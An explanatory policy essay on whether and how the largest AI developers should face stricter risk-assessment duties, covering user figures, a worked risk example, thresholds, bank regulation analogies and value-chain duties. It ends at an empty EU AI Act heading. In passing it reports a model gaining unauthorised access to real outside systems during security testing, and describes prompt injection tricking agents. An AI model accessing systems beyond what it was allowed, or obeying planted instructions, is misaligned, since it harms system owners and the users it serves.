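# Holding the largest AI developers to account for how they assess risk

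## What it means to hold an AI developer to account for risk assessment

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program trained on enormous quantities of text, images and code so that it can do many kinds of task, from drafting a contract to writing software or operating a web browser. Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, cost so much to train that only a few companies make them. These companies mostly judge for themselves how dangerous their models are.

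A risk assessment covers what harm a model could do, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether it is acceptable. Risk management also includes the safeguards, monitoring and decisions that follow. It is normal for a company to assess its own product. Drug makers run their own trials, but a regulator reads the results and can keep the drug off the market. AI developers in the United States and Europe mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model, and people disagree about how much that should change for the largest developers.

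### The largest developers and their reach

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported more than 1 billion weekly active users in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* on 31 August 2026. By early December it had told reporters that the number had passed 1.2 billion, including more than 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that it had more than two million business customers, as CTV News reported, and has since put the figure at 2.5 million. When it announced its first million business customers, OpenAI included every organisation that actively pays for business use, so a two-person design studio counts the same as a bank. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its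 adjusted losses widen*, and was running at roughly $50 billion a year by the end of September.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses, took in more in the same quarter, $16.96 billion. Part of the gap comes from different accounting. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic also has fewer, larger customers. In *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, Fried (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, and that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay $100,000 a year. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, and for a few hours investors valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading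 debut after record IPO* (2026).

Google is larger than either, though most of its income still comes from search and advertising. *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) puts the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The cloud business brought in $30.71 billion of that, about double its revenue a year before. The article also reports a claim by Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) specifies that these are monthly users. OpenAI counts weekly users, so someone who opens each app once a month is in all of Google's totals but only some of OpenAI's.

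Both counts also miss a good deal of use. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode answer search queries with generated text, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described them as part of one search experience. A person can therefore read a model's output without choosing to use a chatbot. Other people use Google's models through products built by outside companies. By October 2026 that traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, according to Rijo's figures, and no user count shows how many people it served.

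Companies can also be large in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic are large as model makers. Nvidia is large as a supplier, designing most of the chips that developers use to train and run their models. Amazon and Microsoft train their own models but matter more for the data centres they rent out and the software and online marketplaces through which they sell other companies' models. Meta trains models and can offer them to the billions of people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Google does all of these things.

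The companies' roles also overlap. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Fried points out that all three invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. A rule for "the biggest AI companies" will therefore cover different firms depending on whether its drafters measure size by revenue, computing power or users.

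### From chips to the people affected

The value chain is the sequence of actors that connects all these companies to the public. For an assistant that answers bank customers' questions, for example, Nvidia designs the chips, a manufacturer such as TSMC makes them, and a cloud company installs them in a data centre. There a developer trains a model on data it has collected or bought. A software firm, known as a downstream developer, builds the assistant on top of that model, and the bank that offers it to customers is the deployer. When a customer asks about a loan, the answer may also affect a spouse who has never used the assistant. Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, place frontier developers, application developers and users at the core of this chain. Around the core they put those who assess it, such as auditors and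 designers of benchmark tests, and those with market power over it, such as investors, insurers and employees. Five years ago, they argue, it was reasonable to hold the team that built an application responsible for it, but many applications now rely on a few frontier models whose abilities even their owners understand poorly. The bank can test how its assistant talks about loans, but it has no practical way to find out what else the underlying model can do. A large part of the assessment therefore falls to the model's developer, however the duties are divided.

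### One risk assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that is very good at writing and running code, and hopes to release it next month.

The developer's staff begin by listing the ways the model could do harm. They look at what went wrong with earlier models, consult specialists in weapons, computer security and mental health, and describe each risk as a scenario with people in it. One scenario might be a moderately skilled criminal gang using the model to break into company networks and demand a ransom. The list matters because nobody will test for a risk that isn't on it.

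They then test the model. For the ransom scenario, they might build practice networks with known weaknesses and count how many the model can break into. They might also give two groups of people the same task, one with the model and one without, and measure the difference in their results, which researchers call uplift. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. The tests themselves can cause harm. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing.

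Next the staff have to turn test scores into an estimate of likelihood and severity. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 gangs attempt such a break-in each year, that 1% succeed without the model and 3% would succeed with it, and that each success costs the victim $5 million. The model then adds 20 successful attacks a year (1,000 × 0.02), or $100 million in expected harm. The tests on practice networks help estimate only the 3%, and only roughly. The other inputs come from crime statistics and guesswork.

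An average like this also hides whether the risk comes from many smaller losses or one rare disaster. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster also averages $100 million a year. Most people would treat that differently from twenty ransoms, because nobody could easily cover the loss, so a careful assessor keeps the two separate.

The company now compares its estimate with a limit, say $20 million a year, and finds that the model is well over it. Somebody has to decide how much harm to other people is acceptable in return for the model's benefits, because test results alone can't determine the limit. In practice, developers rarely write the limit in dollars because their estimates are too unreliable. Their safety frameworks, the published policies on what they test for and how they respond to the results, mostly name a capability instead, such as breaking into a well-defended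 network without human help.

Since the model is over the limit, the company looks for safeguards. It can train the model to refuse such requests, run a second program that scans conversations for signs of an attack, or check the identity of customers who want the strongest version. If these measures together remove the model's help in 90% of cases, the added harm falls to $10 million and the model passes. If they work in only 70% of cases, the added harm is $30 million and the model fails. The break-even point is 80%. Whether the model passes therefore depends on one estimate of how well the safeguards work, and the people who made that estimate have colleagues waiting to release the model.

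Once senior managers have the estimate, they decide whether to release the model to everyone, offer it to a few vetted customers, delay it, or keep it for internal use, which carries its own risks. They know what a delay would cost in revenue and what their competitors are about to launch. If they release the model, the company usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards.

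The assessment should continue after release, because people use a model under different conditions from those in which it was tested. Percy and d'Avila Garcez take the idea of an evaluation gap from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that systems often do well in controlled tests before release and then behave unpredictably in the real world. Customers are unpredictable too. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, which it found out only later. According to Fried, some outside experts think that much of this was distillation, which means querying a model on a vast scale to train another one. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many customers were planning attacks, but better evidence that a developer can sell a lot of access before it learns what the buyers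 are doing. If monitoring showed that the safeguards in the ransom case worked 70% of the time, the company would be back over its limit, with millions of people already using the model.

### Who answers, to whom, for what and with what consequence

An organization is accountable when it must answer to another party for particular conduct and faces a consequence if its answer is not good enough. The other party must be able to ask questions and reach its own verdict. If nobody can question the answer, giving it is only publicity. The questioner is only an adviser if a poor answer has no consequence.

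When a company tests its own model, publishes the result and decides on release alone, the company answers in a sense, though an outsider may never learn which manager approved the model or over whose objections. It answers to readers of the system card, who can criticise it but cannot demand the raw test results or another experiment. It answers for the tests it chose to report, and if its staff left a risk off the list, readers are unlikely to notice. Customers, journalists and its own employees decide what consequences it faces, based on what the company has told them. In the ransom example, an outsider would probably read that the safeguards were effective and could not find out whether that meant 90% or 70%.

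People inside a company, starting with the board of directors, can ask harder questions. Anthropic has gone further than most in designing for this. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The trustees' power to remove directors is a real sanction, and on paper this is an accountability relation with all four parts. But everyone in that relation holds their position under the company's own charter, and people harmed by a model have no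 part in it.

Investors are better placed than the public to hold a developer to account, because American securities law lets them sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, by Nolan's count. But the securities rules were written to protect people who buy shares, so they mainly require companies to disclose risks to the business. A prospectus could omit a danger that falls wholly on outsiders, and would never cost the company much, without misleading shareholders.

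Some evidence suggests that when nobody can compel companies to disclose information, they disclose less as the subject gets more specific and more awkward. *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, a World Benchmarking Alliance assessment of 200 large technology companies, found that 77 had published principles for ethical AI and 24 explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had comprehensively assessed how its AI systems affect human rights. The sample extends well beyond AI developers, to firms such as Uber and Spotify, and a human rights assessment differs from testing whether a model can break into a network. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect companies to be more open about dangerous capabilities.

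Percy and d'Avila Garcez doubt that the usual remedies work. Companies have tried boards of eminent outside observers, but these could not change the firm's decisions, so their members took their complaints to the public. Independent directors and government hearings are in principle the strongest checks a society has, but in their view even these do not seem to work on the companies building disruptive AI. That may be too sweeping, since a regulator that can fine a company has a power that a hearing lacks. The candidates for the missing role also differ in what they can make a company do. An outside auditor can see the evidence behind a system card but may have no power to stop a release. A court can order a company to pay, though usually only after somebody has been hurt.

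## Should the largest developers face higher standards?

A law that held the largest developers to higher standards might make them test more, monitor for longer, open their records to outside auditors or appoint a risk officer who answers to the board. Smaller companies would have to do less of this, or none. Several arguments favour such a law, but they don't all support the same duties.

### One flaw, a billion users

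The simplest argument for higher standards is that the same flaw harms more people when a chatbot has more users. Suppose a flaw seriously harms one user in a million each week. It would harm 52 people a year if the chatbot had one million users, and 52,000 if it had one billion, roughly as many as OpenAI has each week. Each user's risk would be the same in both cases, about one in 19,000 a year.

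Both companies would probably miss the flaw before release. A week-long trial with 10,000 people would give each company about a 1% chance of seeing even one case. After release, the large company has 1,000 cases in the first week and can spot the pattern if it looks, while the small one may need months. If the repair costs $10 million at either company, the small one pays about $190,000 for each harm it prevents in the first year, and the large one about $190.

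A thousand small companies with a million users each would together harm as many people as one company with a billion, so the number of users is no reason to think that each user of a popular product deserves more protection. But a dollar spent on safety protects far more people at the large company. Delaying a good model there for a month also deprives a thousand times as many people of its benefits as the same delay at a small company. The number of users is therefore a good argument for making large developers test and monitor more, and a weaker one for making them delay releases.

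A flaw in one model also reaches every product that other companies have built on it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to trick an AI agent that reads it. An attack that works on a widely used model could make systems across the economy malfunction, even if the model has no special capacity for causing disasters. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) points out that such shared components make the risk hard for insurers to evaluate. Losses that hit many customers at once are also harder to insure than the same number of unrelated losses.

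A bank that uses one of these products can't solve the problem alone, because it often doesn't know that its competitors and its payment processor depend on the same model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) compares this with banks' shared dependence on a few cloud companies, which led Britain to create its Critical Third Parties regime. That regime lets financial regulators supervise important suppliers directly. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), Britain was likely to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), published in October, found that no regime yet treated a model provider this way. It proposes limits on how far financial firms can rely on one model, and a charge that rises with that reliance.

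The usual criteria for designating a supplier are how much its service matters, how easily customers could replace it and how many firms rely on it. Company size is not a criterion, so a small company that supplied transcription software to most hospitals might qualify. A very large company might not qualify if its customers could quickly switch to a rival.

### Money, information and control over customers

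Large developers can also afford more testing and monitoring. If a thorough programme cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue at its September 2026 pace, but it would cost more than many start-ups have raised in total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how large AI companies gain an advantage by spreading one-off development costs over more customers, and they can spread the cost of safety tests in the same way. The largest developers therefore can't plausibly argue that testing would ruin them, though being able to pay for it is not in itself a reason to require it.

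A better reason for higher standards is the information that large developers have. Only a model's developer has its raw test results, training details and user logs. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the public relies on large developers to find out what the most advanced models can do, and expect this to continue even if outside testing grows well beyond its present capacity. Small developers also have private information about their models, but a company with a billion users sees rare failures that a small company may never see, and a company training the most capable models is usually the first to encounter a new ability.

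Developers that run models on their own servers also control what customers may do with them, by setting terms of use, scanning requests and closing accounts. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard for all companies, define leverage as the ability to change the wrongful practices of an organisation that causes harm. Under the Principles, a company should use any leverage it has and look for ways to gain some if it has none.

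Small and large developers have the same technical controls over their customers, but a large developer has more bargaining power because a customer with few comparable suppliers has more to lose from a closed account. The large developer still has to notice misuse before it can act, and Anthropic was late to notice the rule-breaking customers it disclosed in its prospectus. A developer has almost no leverage after an open-weight release, because it has published the trained model's internal numbers and anyone can download, run and alter the model.

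### Pressure to release early

The people who judge a model's safety usually work for a company that loses money when a release is delayed. OpenAI takes in more than $3 billion a month, so if a month's delay cost it 5% of sales, it would lose more than $160 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for a binding federal law, wrote in 2026 that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years, and that no external standard prevented this. A company can have good reasons to revise a promise as it learns more, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company is free to withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive.

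Start-ups feel pressure to launch too, and one with six months of cash left may be more desperate than Google. But the leading developers are also watching each other, and any that waits alone may lose customers to the rest. A rule that makes all of them run the same test removes much of the reward for skipping it. To work, the rule has to cover every serious competitor, some of which may be small.

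### What bank regulators measure

Regulators already impose extra duties on the banks whose failure would do the most damage. After the financial crisis of 2008, many governments concluded that they could not safely let certain banks collapse. A bank that expects a rescue has a reason to take bigger risks, since taxpayers will bear part of the loss.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out how regulators from the main financial centres identify these banks. They score each bank on five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, connections with other financial firms, complexity, and how hard the bank would be to replace. The score is the bank's average share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 3% of the total in every category would score 300. The cutoff is 130, and banks further above it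 must hold more capital to absorb losses. Supervisors can also add a bank below the cutoff if they can document a good reason.

Size therefore makes up only a fifth of the score. The committee also deliberately measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, ignoring how likely it is to fail. A similar rule for AI would measure how much harm would follow if a developer's main model malfunctioned or went offline, however good its safety team. Outsiders can't yet reliably tell careful companies from reckless ones, so both would get the heavier duties, even though this may seem unfair to the careful ones.

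*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests giving AI companies duties that grow with their systemic importance, as the bank rules do. Those rules are a better guide to which companies to cover than to what the companies should do. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, but an AI company's reserves could only compensate people harmed by its model, not stop the model from helping an attacker. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, also note that systemic risk in finance refers to failures that cascade through the system, whereas the EU AI Act presumes it mainly from the computing power used in training. A model trained with enormous computing power can still have few users.

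The failure of Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the risk of setting the threshold too high. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, with discretion for regulators above $100 billion. The bank grew past the old threshold but stayed below the new one, and it failed in March 2023. A Federal Reserve review found that the old rules would have required it to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of net outflows under stress. It would have been about $8 billion short in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023. Nobody knows whether those rules would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the bank's managers might have kept it small enough to avoid them.

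### Small companies with dangerous models

A company with ten employees and fifty customers could, in principle, train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and only one of those customers would need to misuse it. Critics of size-based duties conclude that legal duties should depend on a model's capability, regardless of the developer's size.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to expect more companies with little money to reach frontier capabilities. In its mathematical model, each extra unit of computing power improves an AI model less than the last, so the lead of very large models over cheap ones shrinks until these companies can catch up. This forecast rests on assumptions about how training works, and new methods could make it wrong.

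The critics are right about catastrophic misuse, but much of the harm that AI does doesn't require frontier capability. A chatbot with ordinary capabilities can give bad medical advice or respond harmfully to a distressed teenager, and the number of people who use it matters more than its score on a hacking test. The largest developers have also tended to build the most capable systems. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American companies were developing frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars per system.

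Open-weight releases are harder to deal with because the developer can't monitor the copies, withdraw them or stop people from removing the safeguards. It therefore has to assess the model properly before publishing it. An exemption for small companies could excuse a developer from that assessment even though it couldn't correct a mistake later.

Principle 14 of the United Nations Guiding Principles addresses a similar problem for business in general. It gives every company a responsibility to respect human rights, whatever its size, industry, circumstances, ownership or structure. The scale and complexity of a company's measures to meet that responsibility may vary with those factors and with the severity of its adverse impacts. The commentary adds that small and medium-sized companies can also have severe impacts, and must then take corresponding measures regardless of their size. Severity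 depends on the scale and scope of the harm and on whether anyone can put it right.

Principle 17 applies the same idea to due diligence, in which a company finds out what harm it may cause and acts on what it learns. The complexity of this process varies with the company's size, the risk of severe impacts, and the nature and context of its operations. A small AI developer could therefore use simpler procedures than Google for an ordinary product, but would need demanding ones for a model that might help someone build a weapon. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the Principles alone, because they leave legal liability and enforcement largely to national law.

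### Compliance costs and the advantage of being big

Rules can protect large developers from competition because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If filing, testing and legal advice cost $5 million a year, OpenAI would spend 0.01% of its revenue on them and a start-up with $20 million in sales would spend 25%. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that such costs would make the market more concentrated and give consumers fewer choices. Appenzeller and Perault write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and would gain from lighter rules, but the arithmetic is sound.

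It is an argument against giving every company the same duties, and a threshold that exempts small companies largely answers it. Appenzeller and Perault prefer this solution, provided that the threshold uses revenue. They think a Texas proposal to set it at $100 billion would probably separate start-ups from large platforms. Alphabet would pass that threshold in a single quarter, but the proposal would exempt OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known AI developers. OpenAI's revenue was running at about half that level, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $68 billion a year.

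An exemption doesn't stop large companies from influencing what the rules require. They can send more lawyers and engineers to the meetings, and if the standard describes their existing practice, a newcomer with a different method has to change it or prove that it is as good. The risk is clearest with a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats capture by industry as one of the main criticisms of such a body for frontier AI, but argues that careful design can prevent it, with an agency overseeing the body and courts hearing appeals. That is plausible, but it depends on the agency having experts who can challenge the companies' experts.

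### Choosing what to measure

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice after vetoing SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as imperfect but often necessary. Most risks rise gradually, while a threshold splits companies into two groups at a single point. Officials must also pick something they can measure, which is usually only a proxy for the danger. In response to a draft, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wrote that governments face the same difficulty in every other field and cope with it.

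Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start from the purpose of the rule. To spare start-ups, they can use headcount or revenue. Test results fit better if the aim is to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities, and the number of users can serve if the worry is widespread disruption. Lawmakers can then weigh practical considerations, such as how early a company can know the figure, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

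One advantage of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. But compute doesn't measure how people will use the model, and Bommasani and colleagues would use it at most as a first filter to find companies worth a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends that use, arguing that regulation without such a filter would burden start-ups and entrench the biggest companies.

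Fixed thresholds go out of date. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* gives the example of the threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), which the Biden administration introduced in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 passed it in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also stay below it by distilling a small model from a large one. Caputo (2025) sees a deeper problem. Regulators could focus on large companies because progress came from ever bigger initial training runs, which took resources that officials could track. As developers rely more on other methods, progress is less closely tied to those resources.

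Companies also have some choice over what they count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn against counting only the final training run and leaving out discarded attempts. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before that run. A developer that spent $500 million might therefore report $50 million and stay under a $100 million threshold. Regulators would struggle to disprove that figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

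*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) presents causal evidence that some banks temporarily shrink the year-end figures that determine their systemic importance. According to an earlier estimate, reported in *Global banking watchdog cracks down on big lenders gaming capital rules* (Jones, 2024), up to 13 EU banks would have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements without this practice. The Basel Committee (2024) responded by proposing to average the figures over the whole year rather than abandon thresholds. Jones also reports a study showing that the largest banks had become less systemically important on every measure since the rules began, so the threshold may also have had some of the effect regulators wanted.

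AI regulators could borrow the averaging used to score banks. They could also score each developer on its share of an industry total, as is done for banks, so that industry-wide growth alone does not push every developer over the threshold. A threshold set relative to the largest recent training runs, or to the best current models, would go out of date more slowly than a fixed number.

### Regulating the company

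Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan think much of this trouble comes from targeting regulation at models. In a paper they wrote before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office, they propose that a law on frontier AI should apply to large companies and cover everything those companies do that creates risk.

Their first example against model-based rules is SB 1047, which relied on the threshold of 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power when a user asked a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. If a rule instead imposed new duties when a developer found a dangerous capability, the developer would have a reason not to look for one.

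Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules about how AI is used are no better. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments when AI affected people's access to jobs, loans or other important services. They argue that an employer might have needed an assessment merely to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. The employer would also have no good way to find out whether a model had learned during training to deceive people.

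Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug makers. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer can rarely do anything that makes it more dangerous, so regulators can concentrate on the product. Poor management at a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. They argue that AI developers resemble banks because the safety of a widely used system depends on constant monitoring and on what else happens inside the company. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Two models that are harmless separately might also be dangerous together, for instance if one is a skilled agent and the other can explain how to make a pathogen.

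As an example, the paper suggests covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Requirements could range from disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of a nuclear power plant, and the paper takes no position on which is right. One practical benefit of regulating companies rather than individual models is that a company could report new capabilities and precautions at regular intervals, so nobody would need to argue about whether an update counts as a new model.

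Three weeks earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had called generic company-level thresholds generally undesirable. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an influential model despite its small size, and warned that ordinary measures of size could catch established firms that were only experimenting with AI. The $1 billion trigger avoids the second problem by counting only AI research, but it can still miss a small company that builds an influential model. Appenzeller and Perault, writing from the investors' side, object to any threshold that depends on development costs, because start-ups raise large sums in order to spend them on research.

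Ball and Ramakrishnan recognize that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold, but reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. They find it harder to answer the worry that dangerous capabilities will spread to companies far below the threshold. They say that large developers would still pose distinctive risks and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else.

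Their best arguments concern what the duties should cover. Rules about individual models would probably miss a company's failures, such as a stolen training method or a missing internal check. It doesn't follow that spending should decide which companies have those duties. The paper mentions a hybrid in which training one sufficiently large model would bring the whole company under the rules, and a dangerous test result could do the same.

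### Four firms, four measures

The choice of measure matters most for companies that are large in one respect and small in another. The table applies four tests to four invented firms. The compute and revenue thresholds match those in California's law, and the user threshold is arbitrary. The capability threshold comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.

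| Invented firm | Training compute: over 10^26 operations | Revenue: over $500 million a year | Users: over 100 million a month | Capability: within a year of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | Yes (5 × 10^26) | Yes ($40 billion) | Yes (900 million) | Yes (the best) |
| Frontier start-up | No (4 × 10^25) | No ($30 million) | No (400,000) | Yes (four months behind) |
| Open-weight lab | Yes (2 × 10^26) | No ($60 million) | Unknown (3 million on its own site) | Yes (eight months behind) |
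| Popular app | No (trains nothing) | Yes ($900 million) | Yes (150 million) | Depends on the definition |

A law that requires both high compute and high revenue covers only the giant. A law that requires either one also covers the lab and the app, but not the start-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover only the giant if the start-up spends $200 million a year on research and the lab spends $400 million.

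Only the capability test covers the start-up, and somebody has to run that test to find out. It could help if regulators set the compute line at 10^25 operations and used it only to decide which companies must take a short set of tests. The start-up would have to take them, and so would many companies with harmless models, which could then go back to their work. The short tests would have to be cheap, or they would burden small companies in the way thresholds are meant to prevent.

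Nobody knows how many people use the lab's model, because they can run copies without telling the lab. A duty triggered by the number of users would probably not apply to the lab until the model was already in wide use, and by then the lab could no longer change the copies.

The app is the only one of the four with no model of its own. It might still count as frontier AI under the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which includes systems built around models. If it runs on the giant's model, it can check its users' ages, watch for signs of distress in their conversations and switch off a feature that causes harm. It can't inspect the model's training or fix faults in the model, and repeating all of the giant's tests would be expensive and probably reveal little that the giant doesn't already know.

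## Who must assess what along the value chain

The model's developer, the downstream developer and the deployer each know things about a product that the other two don't. A thorough assessment therefore needs work from all three, but each has an incentive to leave that work to the others.

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) sets out what each actor in that chain should do. BSR is a nonprofit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and people at OpenAI and Google gave it input. Those ties probably helped it learn how the work is done inside companies, but they are also a reason to scrutinize its claims about the limits of what model developers can do.

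### How one harm passes through five stages

BSR's team interviewed people from every part of the industry, consulted academics and campaign groups, and drew on confidential assessments of particular products from the previous two years. They went through the rights in the main international treaties, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and asked how generative AI could harm each one. Following the UN Guiding Principles, they didn't let benefits cancel out harms, so a company whose chatbot injures a patient has to address that injury however many other patients it helps. They didn't estimate how likely each harm was, because such estimates would be of little use for an industry with so many different products. Companies can therefore use the assessment to identify possible harms, but each still has to assess how likely those harms are with its own products.

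One of BSR's examples is a tool that screens job applications and favours men. At the first stage, a data supplier provides more CVs from well-qualified men than from well-qualified women. The model's developer doesn't correct the resulting bias. A downstream developer builds the screening tool without testing for bias and sells it to a public employer. The tool has a manual mode that hides applicants' names, but the employer, as deployer, doesn't teach its staff to use it. The recruiters, who are the users, accept the tool's results without checking them. Any of the five could have prevented or reduced the harm.

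Mistakes early in the chain are hard to undo, since removing a pattern from a model can mean retraining it. Suppliers may leave private information or hateful language in their data. Model developers may test for too few risks, or publish good results without explaining the tests' limits, which gives everyone downstream false confidence. When a downstream developer fine-tunes a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, the model's behaviour changes and the original test results may no longer apply. Deployers may use a product for something it does badly, and BSR warns that some may refuse to pay for safety because they think it is the developers' job. Users may trust a confident answer too much, or deliberately misuse the product.

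BSR asks model developers to set standards for the data they buy, to publish their test methods and the risks they found, and to write guidance for companies that build on the model. They could require those companies by contract to follow it. They should also check a customer's human rights record before granting access, and support smaller customers that can't afford much safety work. Downstream developers should involve deployers and users from the design stage onward and build in an easy way to report problems. Deployers should pass those problems on, train their staff and consider whose jobs the product may replace.

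Whether a company should help remedy a harm depends on how closely it is connected to that harm. A company that causes or contributes to the harm should help remedy it. A company that is only directly linked to the harm, for example through a customer, should use its leverage over that customer but doesn't have to provide a remedy. In BSR's example, a company that sells an image generator and does nothing to stop users from making nude pictures of real people contributes to the harm. If the company had reasonable safeguards, it would probably only be directly linked to the harm.

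This rewards precaution, but if several companies each took reasonable care and their small errors together injured someone, none of them might owe a remedy. Each company also judges its own care, at least until a court or regulator examines it. BSR does want a single contact to coordinate any remedy that involves several companies, so that they can't keep sending the victim to one another.

### What developers required of their customers in 2024

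BSR's advice relies heavily on developers using contracts to influence their customers. In February 2024, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, reported that developers were doing little of this. Its report, *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, compared the safeguards on developers' own chatbots with what developers required of companies that used the same models through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's.

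The developers' own chatbots came with filters that users couldn't change. Most developers only recommended safeguards to outside companies, though Microsoft required a content filter. Outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone enforced the usage rules. OpenAI banned chatbots for romantic companionship from its GPT Store, where people share customised versions of ChatGPT, but within two days of opening, the store had hundreds of AI girlfriends. The think tank wanted developers to turn filters on by default, make customers justify turning them off, and cut off customers who broke the rules. It also wanted users of any product to have a simple way to report problems to both the model's developer and the company running the product.

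Six months later it reread the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) reports that none had made the recommended changes. All six offered safety tools, but only Microsoft reviewed customers' requests to weaken its abuse monitoring. Users of Snapchat's My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology, could report a bad answer to Snapchat, but OpenAI didn't require Snapchat to pass the report on. Users who wanted to tell OpenAI directly had to search its website for a form. A company that breaks a developer's rules has no incentive to forward complaints about itself, so a developer that relies on its customers to forward them will miss some of the worst cases.

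The reviewers worked from public documents and would have missed any private enforcement. The six companies have also had more than two years to rewrite their terms, so a downstream developer can't rely on the 2024 reviews to learn what it must do today. Anthropic has since published one figure of the kind the think tank wanted, the share of revenue from rule-breaking customers, though in a prospectus for investors.

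### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

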